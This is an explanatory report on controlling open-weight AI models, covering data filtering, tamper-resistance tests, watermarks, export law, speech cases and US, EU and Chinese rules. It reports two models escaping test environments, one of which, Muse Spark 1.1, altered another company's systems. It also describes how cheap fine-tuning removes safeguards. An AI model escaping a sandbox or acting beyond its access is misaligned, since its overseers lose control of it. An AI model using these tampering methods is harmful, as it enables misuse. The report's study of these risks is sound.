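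The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens about the filtered subject, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary text, which can accidentally destroy such safeguards, did not restore the missing knowledge.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in front of each question, the filtered models did well. They think giving such a model a search tool would add little danger, because a person could run the same search. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering might still help, since experts find answers online more easily than novices do and the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of this on large models.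 Another safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It stopped models from using the passages, but nothing O'Brien's team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

Filtering also seems to work for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can limit cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot's result with K3.1 Pro is not encouraging, since removing cyber material only modestly lowered the model's score on the company's own test.

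### What it costs to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing for an attacker who has the skill and a suitable set of texts. O'Brien and colleagues expect the texts to be the harder part. The harmless biology texts and questions they used belong to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think a dangerous collection could be much harder to assemble.

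Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran their own experiments on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving those proteins and hardly changed their performance on other proteins.

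Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in rented processor time. The team already had the sequences it had removed, so it did not have to find them. A filter can therefore protect a model much better if the missing material is hard for an attacker to find.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make a filter more durable by adding a second measure during training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Once every 50 training steps, they also adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, an attacker then needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The middle column adds unlearning,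 which tries to erase the knowledge from a finished model.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression tripled the attacker's work in the smallest model and multiplied it by 20 in the largest. It also slightly reduced the models' general ability, and reduced their ability in biology, the neighbouring subject, somewhat more. The increase in protection with model size is promising, but the attacker's work on the largest model, 2.09 million tokens, is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train it. Kimi K3 is roughly 2,700 times the size of that model, and nobody has shown that the trend continues to that size.

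Most frontier developers already do some basic data filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that the developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how much protection a published model has.

### Training models to resist tampering

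Developers can also try to protect a model that already has dangerous knowledge. One approach is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the weights so that the attack is less likely to succeed. Inventors often report that such defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack these defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps.

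Researchers had tested their own defences in different ways, so their results were hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a common test on 21 open-weight models, five of which already included published defences. It tampered with each model in nine ways, searching for the settings that did the most damage. It scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with more compliant, specific and convincing answers scoring higher. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal.

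Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. One published defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model scored 0.18 on the general knowledge test, against about 0.45 for the unprotected one. Some defences did much better against a deliberately weakened attack, which may explain why their inventors had reported better results. Rivalry is unlikely to explain the failures, since one of the defences came from Stephen Casper, a co-author of the test.

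Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but smaller trials with models of 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. The test covered defences that train a model to refuse harmful requests. It did not cover filtering, which keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. On present evidence, filtering is more durable, though neither defence would make it safe to publish a model with truly dangerous abilities.

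Developers may eventually be able to leave the dangerous part of a model out of the release. Researchers have trained models so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in a small group of weights, which a developer can delete before publishing the rest. The developer could still keep the complete model for trusted users, whereas filtering means giving up the capability altogether. Tse and colleagues caution that the method has worked only at small scale so far.

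### Removing and tracing copies

Once the weights are public, people other than the releaser must provide most of the remaining controls. A hosting platform can delete a model or check who users are before they download it. Deletion mainly stops people who would have found the model through a search. It does not remove copies from private machines, other platforms or file-sharing networks. It works best before a model has spread, and Hugging Face acted too late with GPT-4chan.

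Platforms also struggle to find the models that break their rules, as Casper and colleagues point out. A thorough check would involve trying to tamper with each model, which takes computing power. Even at an illustrative $10 a model, checking 1.86 million models on Hugging Face would cost more than $18 million, and people keep uploading new ones. Platforms can't rely on labels either, because restrictions on how people may use a model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Models labelled "abliterated" are easy to find, but if platforms began deleting them, uploaders could choose another name.

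A platform that deletes a model may also want to delete its derivatives, but their publishers do not always say which model they started from. Researchers can often identify the original model by comparing weights, because a fine-tuned copy still resembles it. This can help developers enforce their licences and investigators see how far a model has spread. But researchers need access to the files, so they cannot find copies that people keep private.

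Watermarks are hidden marks in a model's output or in its weights. A hosted service can mark all the text and images it generates so that software can later recognise them as AI-made, but someone who runs a private copy can switch the marking off. A mark in the weights is harder to remove. It may be an unusual response that only this model gives, or a faint pattern in the numbers. Further changes to the weights can still erase it, and developers struggle to make a mark that is hard both to erase and to notice. Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat watermarks and ancestry tests with some effort, but expect these tools to make anonymous misuse harder and to help investigators afterwards.

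Watermarks could be especially useful against leaks. If a developer put a different mark in each early customer's copy, it could trace leaked files to the customer whose copy they came from. This might deter someone like the employee who leaked Miqu, though it would not undo a leak.

### Hosting companies and the cost of hardware

People without the hardware to run a model have to use it through a company that runs it, and that company can check customers' identities, filter requests and close accounts. For the largest models, these controls would cover most users, because few people own the 18 or more H100 processors that K3 needs. But many companies can offer the same model, so a customer banned by one can go to another with looser rules.

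Customers can also rent the processors and run the model themselves. If an H100 rents for $4 an hour, as Maiwald and colleagues assume, 18 of them cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. Industry estimates put Anthropic's Mythos at about 8 trillion parameters. If someone leaked a model of that size, compressed as tightly as K3, running it would take about 50 H100s and cost $200 an hour. That would deter most hobbyists but not a well-funded criminal group.

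Fine-tuning such a large model takes more skill and equipment than using it, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But one of these groups could publish an altered version for others to use. Hardware costs also become less of an obstacle each year, as processors improve and smaller models gain abilities that once required larger ones.

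Developers could make hardware a stronger obstacle by encrypting the weights so that they run only on authorised machines. Nobody has demonstrated this with a frontier model. Encryption would also remove much of the independence that people want from open weights, since users would again need the developer's permission.

### Preparing for what comes next

If these measures cannot reliably prevent misuse, people can still prepare to limit the damage. Dangerous abilities usually appear first in closed models, which gives defenders time to prepare before an open-weight model catches up. For cyber skills, catching up has recently taken four to seven months. This time is useful only if developers of closed models stay ahead, say what their models can do and let defenders use them.

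When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it would not release the model to the public, citing its ability to find flaws in software. Instead, it gave access to more than 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws in important programs. The programme, called Project Glasswing, later grew to about 200 organisations, some of them in power, water and healthcare.

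The partners found flaws much faster than people could fix them. Mozilla did well, announcing within two weeks that it had repaired 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. In May, Anthropic said its first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, by September they had disclosed only 10% of the flaws they had found, and less than 1% had been repaired. Garrity was probably counting a larger or different set of flaws, since Mozilla's 271 repairs alone would be almost 3% of 10,000. Still, people have to confirm and repair most flaws themselves, so their time limits the number of repairs even with a better model.

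The backlog may be less dangerous than it sounds. Mythos classed about 90% of the flaws as severe, while the software's maintainers rated closer to 60% that way. Defenders may also have had less of a head start than Anthropic's announcement implied. In one independent test, all eight open models found a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a notable discovery by Mythos, though a single flaw is weak evidence about the thousands of others.

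For the first nine weeks, only Anthropic's chosen partners could use a model of this class. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class that passes cyber requests to a weaker model, so defenders kept some of their advantage. They would lose it once anyone could download an equally capable model. At the usual lag between closed and open-weight models, that would have happened between August and November. It seems to have taken longer, because in October the best open-weight model for cyber work was only about level with the closed models of February or March.

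Defenders therefore had at least six months. That was plenty of time for Mozilla, which has experienced staff and can send updates directly to its users, but far too little for most other software if Garrity's figures are even roughly right. Fixing a flaw can also alert attackers to it, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. A hospital or water company with old equipment may take much longer to install an update than a browser user.

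Restricted access also has problems. Several unauthorised people reportedly got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, using details from a data breach at another company. They reached the service, not the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. Many legitimate defenders, including some European banks, had no access, and Mistral began developing its own model in response. In October Anthropic started offering free scans to open-source projects that qualify. This helps some of the volunteers who maintain widely used software, but they have to check the reports themselves because nobody at Anthropic checks them first.

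A few months would help much less against a biological threat, where defences can take years to build. But governments can begin before a particular model appears. Özcan and colleagues call for stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger cybersecurity standards for energy grids and nuclear plants. They also want AI safety institutes to share their findings with specialist bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Screening DNA orders works the same way whether a would-be attacker's model came from a company, a thief or a foreign government, and fine-tuning the model does not get round it. However, screening fails if the attacker can find a supplier that does not do it.

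Tse and colleagues argue that the capability a developer can safely release depends on how well society can withstand misuse. By that standard, the same model might be acceptable in one country and too dangerous in another. But published weights become available to every country at once, including those least prepared for misuse.

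## Can a government stop a release at home?

A government that wants to stop a release has to act before the upload, because no order can recall the copies afterwards. It also needs a law that applies to the developer before that point. In the United States, no federal statute requires a company to ask permission before publishing weights. Export law is the nearest thing to a control, but it makes a large exception for material that anyone can obtain.

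### What export law leaves out

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. It interprets "export" broadly, so the term can cover giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. It can also cover making software available for download abroad, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

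Published material falls outside these rules. The regulations treat unclassified software or technology as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The exclusion protects ordinary science. For years BIS told researchers they needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, even if the paper dealt with a controlled subject.

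When the regulations treat weights as controlled technology, the exclusion for published material can mean more regulation for developers that take more care over who receives their models. A company may need a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer, but it does not need one to post the same weights for the whole world. A gated download probably gets less protection than an open one, because approved users usually promise not to share the files, and material with that restriction does not legally count as published.

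BIS could narrow the exclusion because it is part of a regulation that BIS administers. It has done this for encryption software, where some publishers still have to notify the government. But in January 2025 it could have treated weights similarly and decided against it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled exports. The new category, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Companies would have needed a licence to export these weights to any country. Officials would normally have approved exports to a group of allied countries and refused them elsewhere, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

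BIS was worried about theft, because anyone who steals weights can copy them and send them anywhere at once. It therefore wanted strict security wherever American companies stored weights abroad. It placed no new restrictions on foreign customers who used the models through an app or an API, because those customers never receive the weights.

The Bureau also exempted open-weight models, citing its general practice and a 2024 report in which another part of the Commerce Department had recommended monitoring open weights without restricting them. ArentFox Schiff traces the exemption to the exclusion for published material and mentions an exception for some models derived from open weights. The Bureau also left closed models uncontrolled if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models from the rule.

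Exempting published weights was a reasonable way to avoid controlling what foreigners could already download, but it let publishers set the limit of the controls. A developer that needed a licence to store its weights in a data centre in Poland could apparently have avoided the requirement by publishing them. The rule would have made leaks and thefts less likely, but it would not have stopped a company that chose to release its weights.

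Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including category 4E091, on 19 November 2026, in a new rule that mainly concerns the remote use of American chips.

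### The letter to Anthropic

While the Diffusion Rule was not being enforced, the government used export law against two hosted models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order led Anthropic to take both models offline for everyone.

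The government issued the order in an unpublished letter. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* says the order reportedly relied on rules against exports for military-intelligence use. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners. Fable came back on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules.

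The legal basis for the restrictions on Fable is doubtful. BIS had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they cannot download it or receive any of its code. The Wiley summary cites several advisory opinions to this effect. A court might have treated a hosted language model differently, but the restrictions eased within three weeks.

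The Bureau has traditionally treated offering a model for download as an export, but not offering remote use of it. In practice, the government restricted remote use, which the Diffusion Rule had deliberately left unrestricted, and had no comparable control over downloads. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 in the same month, under a licence with almost no conditions. A foreign company that lost access to Fable could switch to GLM-5.2 and keep its own copy.

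The order worked only because Anthropic still controlled the models. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer commercially too if their government could turn off the switch "from one day to the next".

It is unclear whether a similar letter could stop an American company from publishing weights. The weights are unpublished until the upload, so the government could argue that export law still covers them. The company could answer that the regulations exempt publication and that the letter violates its freedom of speech.

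### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to block publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, but in 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, had commissioned the article from Howard Morland, a journalist with no access to secret files. He worked out the principle of the bomb from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private person discovers it, and lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

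In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren barred The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions and that few countries had the industry to build the bomb. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and that a mistaken decision to allow publication could not be corrected. His reasoning resembles the argument about marginal risk, since much of the harm he feared would come from a country getting the weapon earlier than it otherwise would.

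The injunction lasted about six months. In September, while an appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The appeals court never ruled, so Warren's decision isn't binding on other courts.

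Warren at least had a statute that Congress wrote for nuclear secrets. The government has no equivalent for weights that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The injunction against one publisher also became useless when another had the same material, and an injunction against releasing weights could fail in the same way.

The best-known case about software began when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining the idea. The State Department, which then classed strong encryption as a munition, told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 and won before a district judge.

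In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states upheld that result two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers read and write source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected to the licensing system because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and could refuse a license without effective court review. It stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as expressive.

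The *Bernstein* panel's opinion that code is speech is not binding, though people often cite it as having settled the question. The full court withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the main question.

Other courts have come closer to settling the question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government may have strong enough reasons to regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but allowed Congress to restrict it because of what it did when run.

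Another comparison is with files for weapons. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, to take down its designs for a 3D-printable pistol. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the group's lawsuit continued, giving great weight to national security. It did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

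Weights are further from ordinary speech than Bernstein's program was, because nobody writes them line by line or can read an argument in a trillion numbers. They are closer to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the *Bernstein* panel left out of its ruling. A government lawyer could therefore describe them as a working tool, like the DVD program.

A developer's lawyer could reasonably reply that researchers learn from weights, as the papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed show, and that a ban on publishing would stop that exchange along with the misuse. The lawyer could add that people use a lot of judgement in choosing a model's training data and charter of principles, although this doesn't make the finished numbers any easier to read.

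American courts do not appear to have ruled on weights directly. If they followed *Corley*, the government would have to show that a restriction served an important purpose and did not burden much more speech than necessary. A law that applied only to models with defined dangerous capabilities, set a short deadline for the decision and gave the developer a quick route to court would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. A restriction imposed by an unpublished letter that stated no standard would be much harder to defend, especially if the government could not explain why a similar model was already on Hugging Face.

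### The federal review of August 2026

The Trump administration's review programme for frontier models avoids these questions because participation is formally voluntary. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the public knows little about the programme, and that the government could threaten export controls or another intervention against companies that refuse to take part. After the June letter, a company with a closed model has good reason to take such a threat seriously.

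The review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy credits a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, which feared that officials were about to restrict Chinese open models over distillation. By his account, the campaigners had argued against a ban, and the administration went further by also exempting open models from testing.

MacCarthy illustrates the problem with Meta. During a security test of its closed model Muse Spark 1.1, an outside tester set up the environment wrongly, and the model got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after it began selling access to the model. At the time, it was planning to release the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting a model from review because its developer intends to give up control of it. Kimi K3, whose weights were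 already public, also got out of a test environment, but it did not break into anyone else's systems.

Critics of such reviews say that testing an open model is pointless because people can strip out its safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also weaken closed models through fine-tuning or copy their abilities by distillation. This is true, but a company that hosts a closed model can screen the fine-tuning and close a user's account. A better reply is that a reviewer can remove the refusals first and test what is left, as the Apertus team did with its own models. The result would help to decide whether to publish, however quickly people removed the safeguards afterwards.

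MacCarthy also accepts that a mandatory review needs to be backed by a ban on models that fail it. He thinks a ban could work reasonably well inside the United States, because most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, and all of these companies are subject to American law. The ban would still not stop determined criminals who had a copy, so it would be far more effective if it took effect before the weights were uploaded.

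A US developer can currently publish a model without any federal review. Meta released the weights of a version of Muse Spark in October. Any checks it made were its own choice, and the voluntary programme gave no official the power to forbid the release.

### What the states require

In 2024, California nearly gave itself the power to stop a release. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a disaster. The bill would also have let the state's attorney general sue to prevent such a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong opposition, including from supporters of open models who said a developer could not be responsible for everything other people did with its weights.

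SB 53, which California adopted a year later, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

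SB 53's duties cover open releases because the law counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy. If Muse Spark passed the computing threshold, Meta had to publish its report by the time the weights came out. But a developer that discloses an alarming risk has met the reporting requirement, and the law doesn't require it to wait for the state's approval before releasing the weights.

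The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework. A company that had promised not to publish a model above a certain level of risk could therefore be penalized for publishing one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, which is unlikely to outweigh a strong commercial reason to publish. Public evidence of the broken promise might cost the company more, particularly if someone harmed by the model later sued.

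New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

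Illinois also has a frontier law, which appears to add outside audits. An auditor can find that a company skipped its own tests or overstated its safeguards, which may embarrass the company into delaying a release. But a developer can still publish the weights after a bad audit unless the law separately forbids it.

State laws also miss most of the individuals who could cause a release. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the developer itself uses. Someone who fine-tunes a published model at home uses far too little to qualify, even if the altered copy is more dangerous than the original. A leaker who uploads an employer's weights may break a contract or commit a crime, but no one would publish a transparency report beforehand.

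### The European Union

European law goes further on paper. The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, the companies that put them on the European market. Providers of open-source models need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

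To qualify for the exemption, a provider has to publish the weights, describe the model's architecture and use a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that limit commercial use or make large users obtain a separate agreement. Mistral Large 4 seems to fall outside the exemption because hosts need a commercial licence. Apertus fits much better because it has a standard open-source licence.

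Even a fully open model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 calculations in training, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer calculations as posing systemic risk.

As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token of text. By that estimate, the largest model in the first version of Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, would come to about 6 × 10^24 calculations, below the threshold of 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on a similar amount of text, comes to nearly 4 × 10^25. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the threshold after roughly 16 trillion tokens. Any open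 model near the frontier is likely to be above the threshold.

The provider of such a model must test it, including by simulating attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It doesn't need a licence before release. Under a voluntary code of practice, signatories should go ahead only if they themselves judge the remaining risk acceptable. Mistral signed the code and Meta refused.

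The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This maximum is many times larger than California's.

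Recalling a closed model is simple, but a provider cannot retrieve or disable every copy of weights it has published. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that *aims* to get it back, take it out of service or disable its use. A company could delete its files, close its own hosted service and ask platforms and hosting companies to do the same. Private copies would keep running, but the company would have done everything in its power, and a fine for not doing more would be hard to justify.

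Governments have a better chance of restricting a model before its developer publishes the weights. Many developers now sell access to a model before they release its weights, which puts the model on the market while they still have full control of it. Mistral, for example, offered Large 4 through an API for 23 days before it published the weights. In principle, the Commission could have examined the model during that time and, if it found a serious risk, required Mistral to keep the weights private.

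Three weeks gives the Commission little time to gather evidence, probably hear the company's side and prepare a decision that could survive in court. It could start earlier if the provider had notified it during training. But a developer that uploads the weights on the first day leaves no such period, and the Act does not require one. A fixed interval between notice and publication would make the power to restrict a model much more useful.

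Derivative models are even harder to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who publishes the modified copy will usually have no duties as a model provider, although other laws may apply to what people do with it.

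### China

China regulates AI services closely, but its main rules do not clearly cover publishing weights. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public.

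Moonshot's chatbot falls under these rules because people in China use it, but the rules do not clearly require permission to upload the K3 weights for others to download. The chatbot and the weights come from the same training, so the censorship rules still shape what the company publishes. Those rules mainly cover content, however, and a model can satisfy them while being very good at finding software flaws.

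In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued a national AI safety framework warning that flaws in open models can spread to the products built on them and that criminals can adapt such models for their own purposes. The framework is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

Export law could give Beijing a firmer control. China lists technologies that companies need permission to export, and in 2020 it added the kind of recommendation software that TikTok uses, just as the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. The government could also add the weights of advanced models. No published Chinese rule appears to do so yet, or to require companies to keep weights private above a set level of capability.

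It is uncertain whether China will adopt such a rule. The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary, although open release has so far suited both the country's AI companies and its leaders. That is an outside judgement about China's interests and does not show that officials have drafted a rule. President Xi's speech in July combined encouragement with a warning, so it could be read as a sign that a rule is coming or that it is not.

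The lack of a specific rule probably restrains the Chinese government less than it would restrain the US government. Chinese companies depend on official goodwill for permits, contracts and financing, and they are unlikely to win a free-speech case against the central government. An instruction from the right ministry would very likely keep a model private. The authorities had eleven days to give such an instruction before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

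## Can a government stop a release made abroad?

The Chinese government could have told Moonshot to keep Kimi K3's weights private, but the US government could not. Moonshot is a Beijing company, and no American law required it to ask permission before publishing. A US ban on a model would also not apply to many of the people who download it, so a criminal in another country could go on using a copy.

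Governments can extend their laws abroad to some extent. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer a model on the European market, so a developer with European customers has a reason to obey, but one with no sales or assets in Europe can ignore a fine. The United States claims control over many foreign products that depend on American technology. In May 2025, BIS warned that anyone anywhere who used certain Huawei AI chips without its permission was probably breaking US export law, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). Chinese developers have kept using Huawei's chips, and BIS has no practical way to stop them inside China.

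The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would also have covered some closed weights trained abroad (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), but not published weights such as Moonshot's.

The US government can still pressure the people and companies that a foreign developer depends on. Before a release, these include chip suppliers, data centres and the American companies whose models the developer may copy. Afterwards, they include the platforms and hosts that distribute the weights and the customers that use them.

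### Chips and rented computing

US rules have required a licence to ship Nvidia's H100 processors to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips. Operators there built data centres and sold computing time to customers in China.

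On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, 2026). The rule applies wherever the data centre is. It also covers companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

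The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit training, these chips would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 calculations, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A developer that stayed below the threshold could do useful research, but it would struggle to train a frontier model before the model was out of date.

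A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Renting through a broker doesn't avoid it either. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it hard to avoid the rule by splitting a large training run between several small sites.

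The rule applies to chip suppliers and data-centre operators, who want to keep buying American hardware. A supplier must find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the operator won't disclose this, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. An operator needs permission to take on a large Chinese customer, even if it installed its chips long before. Some operators that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

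Chinese developers can still get computing power by renting less than the threshold, using Nvidia chips already in China or buying chips from Huawei, and BIS may grant some licences. Small jobs also remain easy; the fine-tuning that roughly doubled a Qwen model's mathematics score took only 16 H100s.

Other people bear much of the burden. Buyers in the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips regardless of who their customers are, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Katten advises lenders to check a data centre's customers before financing it. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for many Israeli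 chip designers, because the rule also restricts factories that make advanced chips for designers BIS has not approved.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already barred suppliers from exporting chips to third countries to provide computing for Chinese companies.

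Congress may soon add further controls. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

### Have the controls delayed any releases?

The best-known case is GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters that Z.AI had planned to release in November 2026. On 26 November, The Business Times carried a Reuters report in which two unnamed people said the model was late. One of them attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation and predicted that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI did not immediately respond.

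This does not show that the rule has already delayed GLM-5.5. The rule took effect on 19 November, and existing data centres had 90 days to get licences. The only person who linked the rule to the release date was making a forecast. Training runs also go wrong for ordinary reasons, which people close to a company may not want to discuss.

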